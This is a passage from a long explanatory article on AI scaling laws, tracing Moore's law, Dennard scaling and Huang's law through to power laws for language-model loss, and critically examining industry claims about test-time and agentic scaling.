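# Test-time compute and the succession of AI scaling laws since Moore's law

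## What a scaling law is, and the sequence that has been proposed

In computing and artificial intelligence (AI), a scaling law is an empirical relationship between a measure of performance and either a resource or time. The best known is Moore's law, which grew out of a 1965 observation by the engineer Gordon Moore and is usually stated as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Huang's law, a later and faster trend for graphics chips, is named after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia. Since about 2020, researchers have also fitted laws for language models, relating the quality of a model's predictions to its size and to the amount of data and computation used to train it. Since late 2024, executives at Microsoft and Nvidia have spoken of further laws, including one for the computation a model uses while it answers.

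Some people see this list as a succession in which, whenever one law slowed, another became the main source of gains. They conclude that AI will keep improving.

These are laws only in a loose sense. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, remarks that a scaling law may summarise how systems behave without giving a complete causal mechanism. This makes extrapolation risky, because a curve without a known mechanism can bend outside the measured range, and the curve itself can't be used to predict where.

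### What the laws count

Most of the AI scaling laws concern compute, the amount of calculation a task takes. Compute is measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word.

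Training is the process that sets the parameters. In pretraining, its first, general phase, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large body of text while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Inference is the use of the finished model, with the parameters fixed. Developers pay for a training run once, but they pay for inference every time someone asks a question. Test-time compute is another name for inference compute, usually used when a developer deliberately uses more of it to get a better answer.

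The standard measure of pretraining is loss, the error of a model's predictions on held-out text, which it did not train on. Researchers compute loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a probability of one would have a loss of zero. Lower loss is better, but it doesn't directly measure usefulness, since a small fall in loss can go with a large improvement at one task and none at another.

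### Time trends and resource laws

Two quite different things go by the name of scaling law, and much of the confusion about the succession comes from mixing them.

Moore's law and Huang's law are trends over time, so they are naturally expressed as a doubling time, the period over which the quantity doubles. Differences in doubling time that look small compound quickly. Over a decade, doubling every two years gives a 32-fold gain, every 18 months about a hundredfold gain, and every six months about a millionfold gain.

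The pretraining and test-time laws are resource laws. They relate performance to an input such as compute, data or model size, and they don't include time as a variable. Knowing a resource law isn't enough to predict when the next model will arrive, because that depends on when somebody can afford the input.

The pretraining laws take the form of a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For loss $L$ and compute $C$ it reads

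$$L = a\,C^{-b}$$

where $a$ is a constant and the exponent $b$ sets how much each increase in compute buys.

### How the two combine

If the exponent is 0.05, close to the 0.048 that Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, treats as typical of large language models, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by about 11% again. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much.

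The rate at which loss falls over time also depends on how fast compute grows. If the compute in the largest training runs grew fivefold every year, each year would multiply the loss by $5^{-0.05}$, or 0.92, so loss would fall about 8% a year and halve in under nine years. Under the same resource law, if compute only doubled every two years, the usual pace of Moore's law, loss would fall by less than 2% a year and take forty years to halve.

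Nvidia's own figures illustrate how much compute it takes to reduce loss. In March 2026, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang claimed that his company had advanced computing by a factor of a million in ten years, where Moore's law would have given a factor of about a hundred. Taken at face value, the millionfold increase would halve the loss under the same power law, while a hundredfold increase would cut it by about a fifth.

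Lu works out a more careful version, in which compute accumulates from year to year. The model holds electric power constant and lets the efficiency of the machines, their useful calculation per unit of energy, double $\gamma$ times a year. Loss after $t$ years, as a fraction of the loss at the start, is then

$$\frac{L(t)}{L_0} = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t}-1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-0.048}$$

The bracketed term is the total compute to date, as a multiple of what the original machines do in one year. Reducing the loss to 68% of its starting value takes about 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years and, by the same formula, about six years if it doubles every six months. If efficiency never improves, the original machines have to run at constant power for about 3,000 years, to reach some 3,000 times their first-year compute.

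This thought experiment is imprecise because it assumes that one exponent holds across a range of several thousandfold. A pure power law also lets loss fall towards zero, but some of what people write is unpredictable even in principle, so the formulas that researchers fit to real models often include a minimum loss. Even so, with an exponent this small, reducing loss steadily requires exponential growth in compute, so progress under the pretraining law has always depended on hardware improving or spending rising over time.

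### The sequence as its proponents tell it

The comparison with Moore's law came before the talk of new scaling laws. At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella likened the scaling laws of neural networks to Moore's law and its role in the information revolution, according to CRN's *Microsoft Build 2024* (2024).

By autumn 2024, people in the industry were arguing about whether scaling up pretraining would keep improving models. Nadella (2024) addressed the argument in *Ignite Keynote*, a speech in Chicago on 19 November. He conceded that scaling laws were "not physical laws" but empirical observations, and welcomed some scepticism about them. He then announced "the emergence of a new scaling law" for test-time compute, and gave the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that generates a long chain of intermediate text before it answers.

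The same passage of the speech mixes the two kinds of law. Nadella compared Moore's law, which he described as performance doubling every 18 months, with AI, where he saw a doubling "every six months or so". Both are time trends, whereas the new law for test-time compute is a resource law and implies no doubling time. It is also hard to tell what had doubled, because performance, unlike a transistor count, has no unit until a test is specified. In the headline of Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Ignite*, AI "capabilities" are doubling, while in IT-Online's report of a similar statement by Nadella, it is the power of technology overall, including data and algorithms.

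Nvidia's version followed in January 2025, at the CES trade show. A slide in NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) is titled "From one to three scaling laws", and the three are pretraining, post-training and test-time scaling. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to sharpen particular skills. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on tasks and an algorithm reinforces the attempts that score well.

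Huang repeated this account with dates in a January 2026 speech, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026): the language model BERT in 2015, the transformer (the network design behind current language models) in 2017, ChatGPT in 2022 and o1 a year later. BERT actually came out in 2018 and is itself a transformer, and o1 appeared in September 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT. Huang described agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps, as a separate breakthrough in 2024.

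By March 2026 the list had four entries. Huang said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "the next scaling law is the agentic scaling law", because one agent can start many others, much as a company grows by hiring. In April Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, presented the same four laws at the HumanX conference in San Francisco, according to The Shortcut's *Everyone's about to become a CEO*. The full sequence, starting with the two hardware trends, is shown below.

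| Law | Kind | What increases | Claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Time trend | Calendar time | Transistors per chip |
| Huang's law | Time trend | Calendar time | Speed of graphics chips on AI work |
| Pretraining | Resource law | Model size, data, training compute | Lower loss |
| Post-training | Resource law, loosely | Further training on tasks and feedback | Skill at particular kinds of work |
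| Test-time | Resource law | Compute per question | Accuracy on hard questions |
| Agentic | Resource law, loosely | Number of agents at work | More and harder tasks done |

The table uses the word "loosely" because a resource law should give the improvement that a customer gets for the money, and the published descriptions of post-training and test-time scaling in Nvidia's blog post *How Scaling Laws Drive Smarter, More Powerful AI*, by Briski, don't. The post defines the post-training law as the claim that a pretrained model can improve further through a list of techniques. Two of them, pruning and quantization, mainly make a model smaller or cheaper to run. The definition gives no single input to scale and no curve. The post estimates that post-training could take around 30 times the compute of pretraining, but this is the total for all the models that many organisations derive from one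 original. Its figure for test-time scaling is over 100 times the compute of a single pass on challenging queries. Both figures are amounts of compute and don't measure the resulting improvement.

*NVIDIA charts a course from agentic AI to physical AI* (Kinney, 2025) reports that Huang, in his January 2025 speech, called agentic AI "a perfect example of test-time scaling". Fourteen months later, agentic scaling was on the list as a separate, fourth law. There may be a good reason to split them, since a hundred agents working in parallel are not obviously the same as one model thinking a hundred times longer, and the returns could differ. Until someone measures those returns, the fourth law could be a new regularity or a new name for part of the third, so the length of the list is poor evidence that new laws keep appearing.

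Nvidia sells the hardware needed for every kind of scaling on its list, and it is open about the connection. Briski writes that test-time scaling "will drive further demand for accelerated computing". According to Fortune (2026), Huang told investors in February 2026 that "compute is revenues", meaning that AI companies cannot earn money without it. At HumanX, Catanzaro called compute and intelligence "the same thing". Microsoft also has a stake, since it sells cloud computing and products built on OpenAI's models. Both companies could still be right, and Nvidia's engineers see more AI workloads than almost anyone, but the evidence for each law has to come from measurements.

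### Replacement, addition or dependence

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's reliance on scale, responded to Nadella's speech by saying that the goalposts had been moved. One law had become three just as the original was, in his view, ceasing to hold. He argued that the new laws were empirical generalisations that would also stop holding, and that o1's gains were expensive and limited to some kinds of problem. But o1 was an early reasoning model, so its results cannot settle how far the method would go. Marcus also objected that scaling used to let a developer predict a model's performance quite exactly from its data and compute before paying for the training run, whereas the newer claims, he wrote, amount to an expectation that things will get better by some unknown amount. Each law can fairly be tested by whether it comes with a curve specific enough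 to be proved wrong.

Proponents describe three relations between the laws, which are replacement, addition and dependence. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang said that Moore's law "has run out of steam" and that accelerated computing, the use of specialised chips and software for particular kinds of work, takes its place (NVIDIA, 2026). In January 2025 he insisted that the original pretraining law continues and that two more have joined it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he described a loop of dependence, in which agents generate experience, the best of it goes back into pretraining, and the improved model makes better agents.

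These possibilities imply different forecasts. If new laws replace old ones, the end of any single law is harmless as long as a successor arrives in time. If their effects add up, losing one slows progress without stopping it. If the laws depend on one another, and all of them on cheaper compute, a hardware slowdown would affect them all at once, and having many laws would protect progress much less than it seems to.

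Some readers treat the sequence as a forecast. In *AI Scaling Laws Prove Kurzweil Right Again*, Orban takes Nvidia's three laws to mean that AI will avoid a plateau and that its doubling times will keep shrinking, in line with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's theory that computing passes from one paradigm to the next. But although a training run can contradict the number a power law predicts, the expectation that another law will come along specifies no date or size to test. This leaves two questions to check against the record. Did each law replace the one before it, add to it or depend on it? And does the sequence predict anything that an observer could have written down beforehand and checked?

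## How chips became faster: Moore's law, Dennard scaling and Huang's law

The shift from Moore's law to Huang's law has the longest record of any in this succession of scaling laws. Engineers have broken both trends down into their causes, so we can see what slowed, what replaced it, and how much the newer trend still depends on the older one.

### Moore's law

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wiring between them. Moore's famous forecast, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), was about how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, so each component gets cheaper, until defects spoil so many of the larger circuits that the cost per component rises again.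 In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make, and 65,000 by 1975.

That amounted to a doubling every year. Moore based it on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the trend had held, with the complexity of the most complex chips growing about 65,000-fold since 1959. He attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines, which together make 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in the design of circuits and devices, chiefly ways of using less of the surface for insulation and wiring.

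Cleverness was the largest of the three factors, but the densest memory chips of 1975 already packed their components almost as tightly as was practical, and Moore thought better packing could add at most another fourfold gain. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. His own figures support this, since the other two factors together gave a 640-fold gain over 16 years, or a doubling every 21 months. The additional hundredfold gain from cleverness had shortened the doubling time to 12 months.

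The popular 18-month version of Moore's law concerns chip performance rather than transistor count. David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, reasoned that transistors would get faster as well as more numerous, and concluded that performance would double every 18 months, as *Droplet-Based Microfluidic Thermal Management Methods for High Performance Electronic Devices*, a paper on chip cooling, recounts. Moore never predicted this, according to The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry. Nadella used the 18-month figure in his Chicago speech.

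Chip companies organised their research and investment to deliver improvements on Moore's schedule, which in The Chip Letter's view made his forecast partly self-fulfilling. Mollick (2006) points out that Moore nonetheless halved the rate after ten years, despite the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry.

### Dennard scaling

Adding transistors doesn't by itself make a chip faster. For about three decades, chips with more transistors were also faster because of a separate regularity, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Moore had noticed the core of it in 1965, when he wrote that smaller structures could run faster on the same power per unit area.

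Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 times its old length. Its area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 times its old value, so about twice as many fit on a chip. The engineers also cut the operating voltage to 0.7 times its old value. This keeps the electric field inside the transistor (the voltage per unit of distance) at its old strength, so the thinner layers still work. The transistor's current and its capacitance (the charge needed to raise its voltage by one volt) also fall to 0.7 times their old values.

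The time a transistor needs to switch is the charge it has to move divided by the current that moves it. The charge is capacitance times voltage, so the switching time becomes 0.7 × 0.7 ÷ 0.7, which is 0.7. The clock, the signal that sets the pace of a processor's steps, can then run about 1.4 times as fast. The power a transistor uses in switching follows the formula

$$P = C V^2 f$$

where $C$ is capacitance, $V$ is voltage and $f$ is clock frequency. With the new values, power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.49. Area has fallen by the same amount, so the heat from each square millimetre is unchanged. One generation of shrinking gave twice the transistors, each 40% faster, for the same total power.

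Dennard scaling depends on voltage falling as transistors shrink, and in the mid-2000s voltage stopped keeping pace. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor switches slowly. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get through. That thermal energy depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the device, so leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. Eventually leakage wasted too much power and made chips run too hot.

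The formula shows why a fixed voltage was so damaging. The table gives the change from one generation to the next when dimensions shrink to 0.7 times their previous size, ignoring leakage itself.

| | Voltage cut to 0.7, clock 1.4 times as fast | Voltage fixed, clock 1.4 times as fast | Voltage fixed, clock unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
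| Power per unit area | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

With voltage fixed, continuing to raise the clock speed doubles the heat per unit area every generation. Even at a constant clock speed, it rises by about 40% per generation. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004 when it ran into this limit. According to the magazine Asterisk, clock speeds have been flat since that year.

Each generation still gave manufacturers more transistors, so they put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only when the work can be divided. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times as fast. The speed of a single stream of instructions has lagged behind the growth in transistor counts for more than a decade, as The Chip Letter points out. Heat also limits how many cores can run at once, so designers sometimes have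 to leave part of a chip switched off, a problem known as dark silicon.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to this kind of hardware. Most of their computation is multiplying matrices, large grids of numbers, and the individual multiplications within a matrix product don't depend on one another. So a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed to calculate many pixels at once, can spread them over thousands of small arithmetic units.

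### Density in waves

Moore's law outlived Dennard scaling, but it may never have been a smooth exponential. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) studied the density (transistors per unit area) of chips made by Fairchild, Moore's first company, and Intel between 1959 and 2013. They found that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 14 months at first and every 25 months later, which roughly matches Moore's own figures. But processors also doubled in area about every eight years, so density doubled more slowly, every 17 months at first and every 33 months later.

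They then compared the exponential with S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off as a technology nears its limit. Adding several such curves together gives

$$T(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{K_i}{1 + e^{-r_i (t - \tau_i)}}$$

where $T$ is density at time $t$, and each wave $i$ has a ceiling $K_i$, a growth rate $r_i$ and a midpoint $\tau_i$. To choose between models Burg and Ausubel used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores better. The exponential with one change of rate scored −26, two S-curves scored −40, and six scored −46. In the six-wave version, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely moved for three years or more, after which another wave began. They tie the early waves to the planar transistor of 1959, the metal-oxide transistor of 1964 and the silicon gate of 1971, and the last one, more tentatively,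 to printing circuits with deep-ultraviolet lasers.

The case for two waves is stronger than the case for six. Six curves require 18 fitted numbers from at most 55 yearly data points, and the last improvement in the score is small. The fitting procedure also began with an algorithm that looked for steep rises followed by flat stretches, which biased it toward finding steps. The data come from one line of companies, so some of the steps could reflect Intel's product schedule. The data show the slowdown since 2000 more clearly than the number of waves. Burg and Ausubel project one or possibly two more pulses before density levels off, but they describe this extrapolation as speculative.

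More recent evidence comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, in a talk at the National University of Singapore posted in June 2026 (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026). Chipmakers name each manufacturing process after a length in nanometres, but the names no longer match anything on the chip, and Dally called the numbers "a little bit made up". He said the spacing of the metal wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three, rather than the seven the names suggest, between the 28-nanometre process of Nvidia's 2012 chips and the 4-nanometre process of its Blackwell chips. A threefold reduction in both directions would fit up to nine times as many transistors in the same area, whereas doubling every two years for twelve years would have given 64 times as many. Designers can save area in other ways, so nine isn't a strict ceiling, but the shortfall is large.

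The trend may have ended sooner for cost, Moore's original subject. Asterisk reported that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre process, and then rose back to about its 2005 level. Its figures came from the consultancy International Business Strategies and dated from when 3-nanometre chips were the state of the art. The same article found that density was still growing exponentially for buyers who could ignore the price. One consultancy's estimates are weak evidence for such an important claim, but if they are right, Moore's law as he first stated it ended a year before AI researchers began training their best networks on GPUs.

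### Huang's law

At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2018, Huang announced what he called a new law. According to The Chip Letter, he said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, compared with ten times under Moore's law. The speed-up was for molecular simulations, not AI. The tenfold figure matches House's rule that performance doubles every 18 months. Transistor counts that double every two years grow only 5.7 times in five years, so Huang compared his GPUs with the faster version of Moore's law.

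Journalists named Huang's law and shifted its focus to AI. In the Wall Street Journal in 2020, Christopher Mims defined it as the observation that the chips behind AI "more than double in performance every two years". He supported it with a figure from Dally, that Nvidia's chips had become 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020. Mims's definition requires growth of a little over 41% a year, while Dally's figure implies 116% a year, or a doubling every 11 months. The law has therefore had a weak form and a strong form from the start.

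Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, extended the comparison to a factor of 1,000. His chart begins with the K20X GPU of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, and ends with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. He broke the gain into four factors, and they multiply out exactly:

$$16 \times 12.5 \times 2.5 \times 2 = 1000$$

Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth must be calculated with logarithms. The manufacturing process, for example, contributed $\ln 2.5 / \ln 1000$, or about 13%. The Chip Letter understates this share as one fortieth.

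| Source of the gain | What changed | Factor | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | From 32-bit numbers to 8-bit | 16 | 40% |
| Complex instructions | More arithmetic per instruction | 12.5 | 37% |
| Manufacturing process | From 28 to 5 nanometres | 2.5 | 13% |
| Sparsity | Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 10% |

The largest factor comes from using shorter numbers. A computer stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits, and neural networks turn out to tolerate much coarser rounding than scientific calculations do. The saving is more than proportional. In long multiplication every digit of one number meets every digit of the other, so halving the length cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's slides list the energy for one multiplication, measured for an older manufacturing process, as 3.7 picojoules for 32-bit floating-point numbers, 1.1 for 16-bit ones and 0.2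 for 8-bit integers. (A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.)

Complex instructions save energy by spreading the overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. Before a GPU does any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules. On older chips, the instruction then performed one multiplication and one addition, which used only 1.5 picojoules. In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices at once, in units it sells as tensor cores. This instruction performs 128 operations using 110 picojoules, plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. By these figures, the energy per operation fell from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold saving, which is close to the factor of 12.5 that Dally attributes to complex instructions.

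The gain from sparsity depends on the model as well as the chip. A developer can often set half of a network's parameters to zero without much loss of accuracy. Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have been able to skip the zeros if they fall in a regular pattern, two in every group of four, which doubles the chips' speed. The chart counts this doubling in full, although a model not pruned in this pattern gains nothing from it. The earlier figure of 317 also includes the doubling. Dally's older slides, on a website of the computing society ACM, show that the 317-fold gain ends at 1,248 trillion operations per second, the A100 chip's rate with sparsity. Without sparsity the rate is 624 trillion, and the gain since 2012 is about 158-fold.

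Power use rose too. The A100 draws 400 watts and the H100 draws 700, so the H100's 3.2-fold advantage in the chart is only 1.8-fold per watt. Over a longer period, Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubled about every two years. At that pace, loss falls only slowly in Lu's model of training at constant power.

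### A doubling every year, or every 2.3 years

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of AI chips from many manufacturers and finds a much slower trend than Nvidia does. With precision held at 16 bits, performance has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. An earlier edition, which The Chip Letter quotes, gave 32% and 2.5 years. The next table converts each claim to a yearly rate.

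| Claim | Gain | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law for transistors | 2 times in 2 years | 41% | 2 years |
| Moore's law as Huang stated it in 2018 | 10 times in 5 years | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Huang's law, 2018 | 25 times in 5 years | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Dally's figure of 2020 | 317 times in 7.5 years | 116% | 0.9 years |
| Dally's figure of 2023 | 1,000 times in 10 or 11 years | 87–100% | 1.0–1.1 years |
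| Dally's figure of 2026 | 5,000 times in 12 years | 103% | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 16-bit | | 36% | 2.3 years |

(The range for 2023 arises because the chart runs from 2012 to 2023, while Epoch's release dates for its first and last chips, November 2012 and September 2022, are just under ten years apart.)

Most of the gap comes from different definitions of an operation. Nvidia's chart compares 32-bit arithmetic in 2012 with sparse 8-bit arithmetic on the H100. Without the factors for number format and sparsity, the thousandfold gain shrinks to 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31. Over 10 or 11 years that is 37–41% a year, nearly Epoch's rate. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch treats tensor cores as an additional gain and includes many chips that weren't the fastest of their day.

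In Epoch AI's data, the H100 is about 17 times as fast as the K20X on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Blackwell Ultra, released in August 2025, is about 20 times as fast as the K20X. These figures understate the progress, because a company selling chips for AI has little reason to improve 32-bit arithmetic. In *Trends in machine learning hardware*, Epoch AI estimated from limited data that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is about ten times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic.

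Both rates are valid. If a model answers equally well with 8-bit numbers, its owner gets the full speed-up, which a measurement at fixed precision leaves out. But each change of format can happen only once, so the faster rate is a poor guide to the future. The speed-up also takes years to reach users. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* suggests that 8-bit training could become standard only around 2028, about six years after the H100 came out.

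All these rates describe peak arithmetic speed, which a chip reaches only if memory can supply numbers fast enough. Memory has improved much more slowly. Epoch found that the capacity and bandwidth of memory on AI hardware both doubled only about every four years. Over two decades, according to Asterisk, the bandwidth of ordinary memory rose 30-fold while arithmetic speed rose 90,000-fold. Reading from memory also uses far more energy than arithmetic. On Dally's figures, reading one 32-bit number from external memory takes 640 picojoules, some 170 times as much as multiplying it. A chip running a language model has to fetch the model's parameters again at each step of generating text, so the speedup a user sees can be far below the thousandfold gain in the chart.

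### Hruska's objections

The journalist Joel Hruska argued in a 2020 ExtremeTech article, quoted in The Chip Letter, that Huang's law doesn't exist. He thought it couldn't exist independently of Moore's law, that eight years of data weren't enough to declare a law, and that chip designers had been making easy improvements that would run out. He suggested waiting a decade, because if the law was real in 2020, it would still be real in 2030.

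The Chip Letter replies that Huang's law depends only partly on Moore's law, because Dally's breakdown still shows a 400-fold gain without improvements in the manufacturing process. That seems right, though Dally may have underestimated the contribution of the manufacturing process. He explained in 2026 that he measured it by performance per watt, but shrinking transistors also gives designers room for more arithmetic units, and some of that benefit could have been credited to other factors. Still, shorter numbers would have saved energy on a 28-nanometre chip too. Huang's law mainly replaced Dennard scaling, the old source of speed without extra heat, while Moore's law continued to provide more transistors at a slower pace.

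The record is now longer, which partly answers the complaint that it was too short. The Chip Letter counted eleven years of gains by 2023, and Dally's latest figure extends the yearly doubling to twelve years of chips, up to Blackwell. However, the measure changed from molecular simulation to 8-bit and then 4-bit AI arithmetic, and a trend is hard to refute if it can switch to whichever operation has improved most. For a fixed 16-bit format, Epoch's average gain is 36% a year, below even the rate of just over 41% that Mims's weak version requires.

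The Chip Letter largely concedes the point about low-hanging fruit. It proposes a weaker law, under which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but by less and less over time. That is plausible, and it can be made more precise with Moore's 1975 method of checking whether each factor can be repeated.

### Which gains can be repeated

Dally also broke down the gain for Blackwell, the generation in which Nvidia introduced a 4-bit floating-point format. In a 2026 talk, he attributed the 5,000-fold total to number formats (a factor of 32), the manufacturing process (3), sparsity (2) and the use of two pieces of silicon in one GPU (2), which leaves a factor of about 13 for complex instructions. Comparison with the 2023 list shows that the fivefold step from the H100 to Blackwell came from halving the number of bits again, adding a second piece of silicon and a gain of about 20% from the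 process.

Dally admitted that with the second piece, or die, "we kind of cheated a little bit". Each die is already as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Chip area, one of Moore's three sources of growth in 1975, can now increase only by adding dies, which cost money and use power. By Epoch's figures, Blackwell Ultra performs 2.5 times as many 16-bit tensor operations per second as the H100, but the gain per die is about 26% in almost three years.

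Number formats cannot shrink much further. Nvidia has used three of the five halvings between 32 bits and 1. Each halving should cut the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, but Dally's 32-fold total includes only a doubling for the step from 8 bits to 4. If the last two halvings each bring a doubling, together they will provide a 4-fold gain, equal to two years of growth at the historical rate. If each brings the theoretical 4-fold gain, the total will be 16-fold, or four years of growth.

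Those halvings may not be usable. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four, so rounding is severe. Dally gives a worst-case error of 33% for 4-bit integers, 13% for a floating-point version and 9% for one that stores logarithms. Nvidia's engineers compensate by giving each small group of numbers its own scale factor and choosing a range of values that balances rounding errors against errors from cutting off extremes. According to a published summary of Dally's talk, this makes their 4-bit format about as accurate as a 6-bit one. Small errors can build up in training, and Epoch says that stability there is still a challenge at 4 bits.

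Complex instructions can offer little further gain. Dally puts the overhead at about 11% on current GPUs, so removing it entirely would save roughly a tenth of the energy. Sparsity could offer more if models still worked with more than half their parameters at zero, or if chips also skipped zeros among the intermediate results. Dally lists both as future directions, but the gain from sparsity has stayed at a factor of 2 since 2020.

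That leaves the manufacturing process, which gave a factor of 3 in 12 years, or about 10% a year, enough on its own to double performance every seven and a half years. When Moore did the same analysis in 1975, the factors that could continue still gave a doubling every 21 months. Huang's law has depended much more than Moore's law did on gains that can't be repeated.

A list of known factors can't include future inventions. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law* that Nvidia's research group has to keep "inventing and validating fresh ingredients" for each new processor. One of the group's test chips achieved 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times the figure Dally gives for the H100, though it was very small and ran sparse 4-bit arithmetic at very low voltage. Stacking memory on top of the processor could reduce the energy used to move data. Better software alone made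 the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast on a standard set of training benchmarks over two and a half years. Progress well above 10% a year therefore looks likely, but continuing to double every year would take a new improvement as large as the one from changing number formats. None of these candidates has yet shown gains of that size in a product.

The slower rate means that faster chips account for less of the growth in training compute than Dally estimated. He compared his 5,000-fold gain with a ten-million-fold rise in the compute used to train leading models since AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and attributed the remaining factor of 2,000 to running many GPUs in parallel. But the 5,000 counts sparse 4-bit arithmetic, and most developers were still training in 16-bit formats. In 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, the H100 is about 250 times as fast as the K20X was at 32 bits.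 By that measure, a factor of about 40,000 came from using more chips for longer, which developers had to pay for.

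## How loss falls with model size, data and training compute

The value of those extra chips depends on how much the added compute lowers a model's loss. Researchers have been measuring this effect since 2017, and developers have used the resulting formulas to decide how large a model to build and how much text to train it on.

### The first learning curves

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu measured how error falls as training data grows. They studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they cut the dataset into portions, each roughly twice the size of the last, then searched for the best model size for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

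In all four tasks, error followed a power law in the amount of data. The measured exponents were between about 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. For models predicting the next word, the exponent was 0.066, so halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much data. For image classification it was 0.35, so halving the loss would take about seven times as much.

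Better network designs lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper. Two quite different language model designs had almost identical exponents. If this holds generally, a new design reduces the data needed once, and returns then diminish as fast as before.

Hestness and colleagues also expected the power law to hold only over a middle range of dataset sizes. A model with very little data can only guess, and as the data grows, its error eventually approaches a minimum that depends on how unpredictable the task is.

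### Three power laws for transformers

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, extended this work to transformers. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They found that loss follows a separate power law for model size, data and training compute, and that each law applies when the other two resources aren't limiting performance.

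| Scarce resource | Loss | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, $N$ | $(8.8 \times 10^{13} / N)^{0.076}$ | Loss falls by 16% |
| Tokens of data, $D$ | $(5.4 \times 10^{13} / D)^{0.095}$ | Loss falls by 20% |
| Training compute, $C$, in FLOPs | $(2.7 \times 10^{28} / C)^{0.050}$ | Loss falls by 11% |

The shape of the network mattered far less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

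The three resources are linked, because the size of a model and the length of its training determine the compute. For each token, a model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much calculation, another 4 FLOPs. The total is therefore roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, needed about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs by this formula.

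With a fixed compute budget, doubling the parameters means halving the training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, which left $C^{0.27}$ for data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." By their result, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

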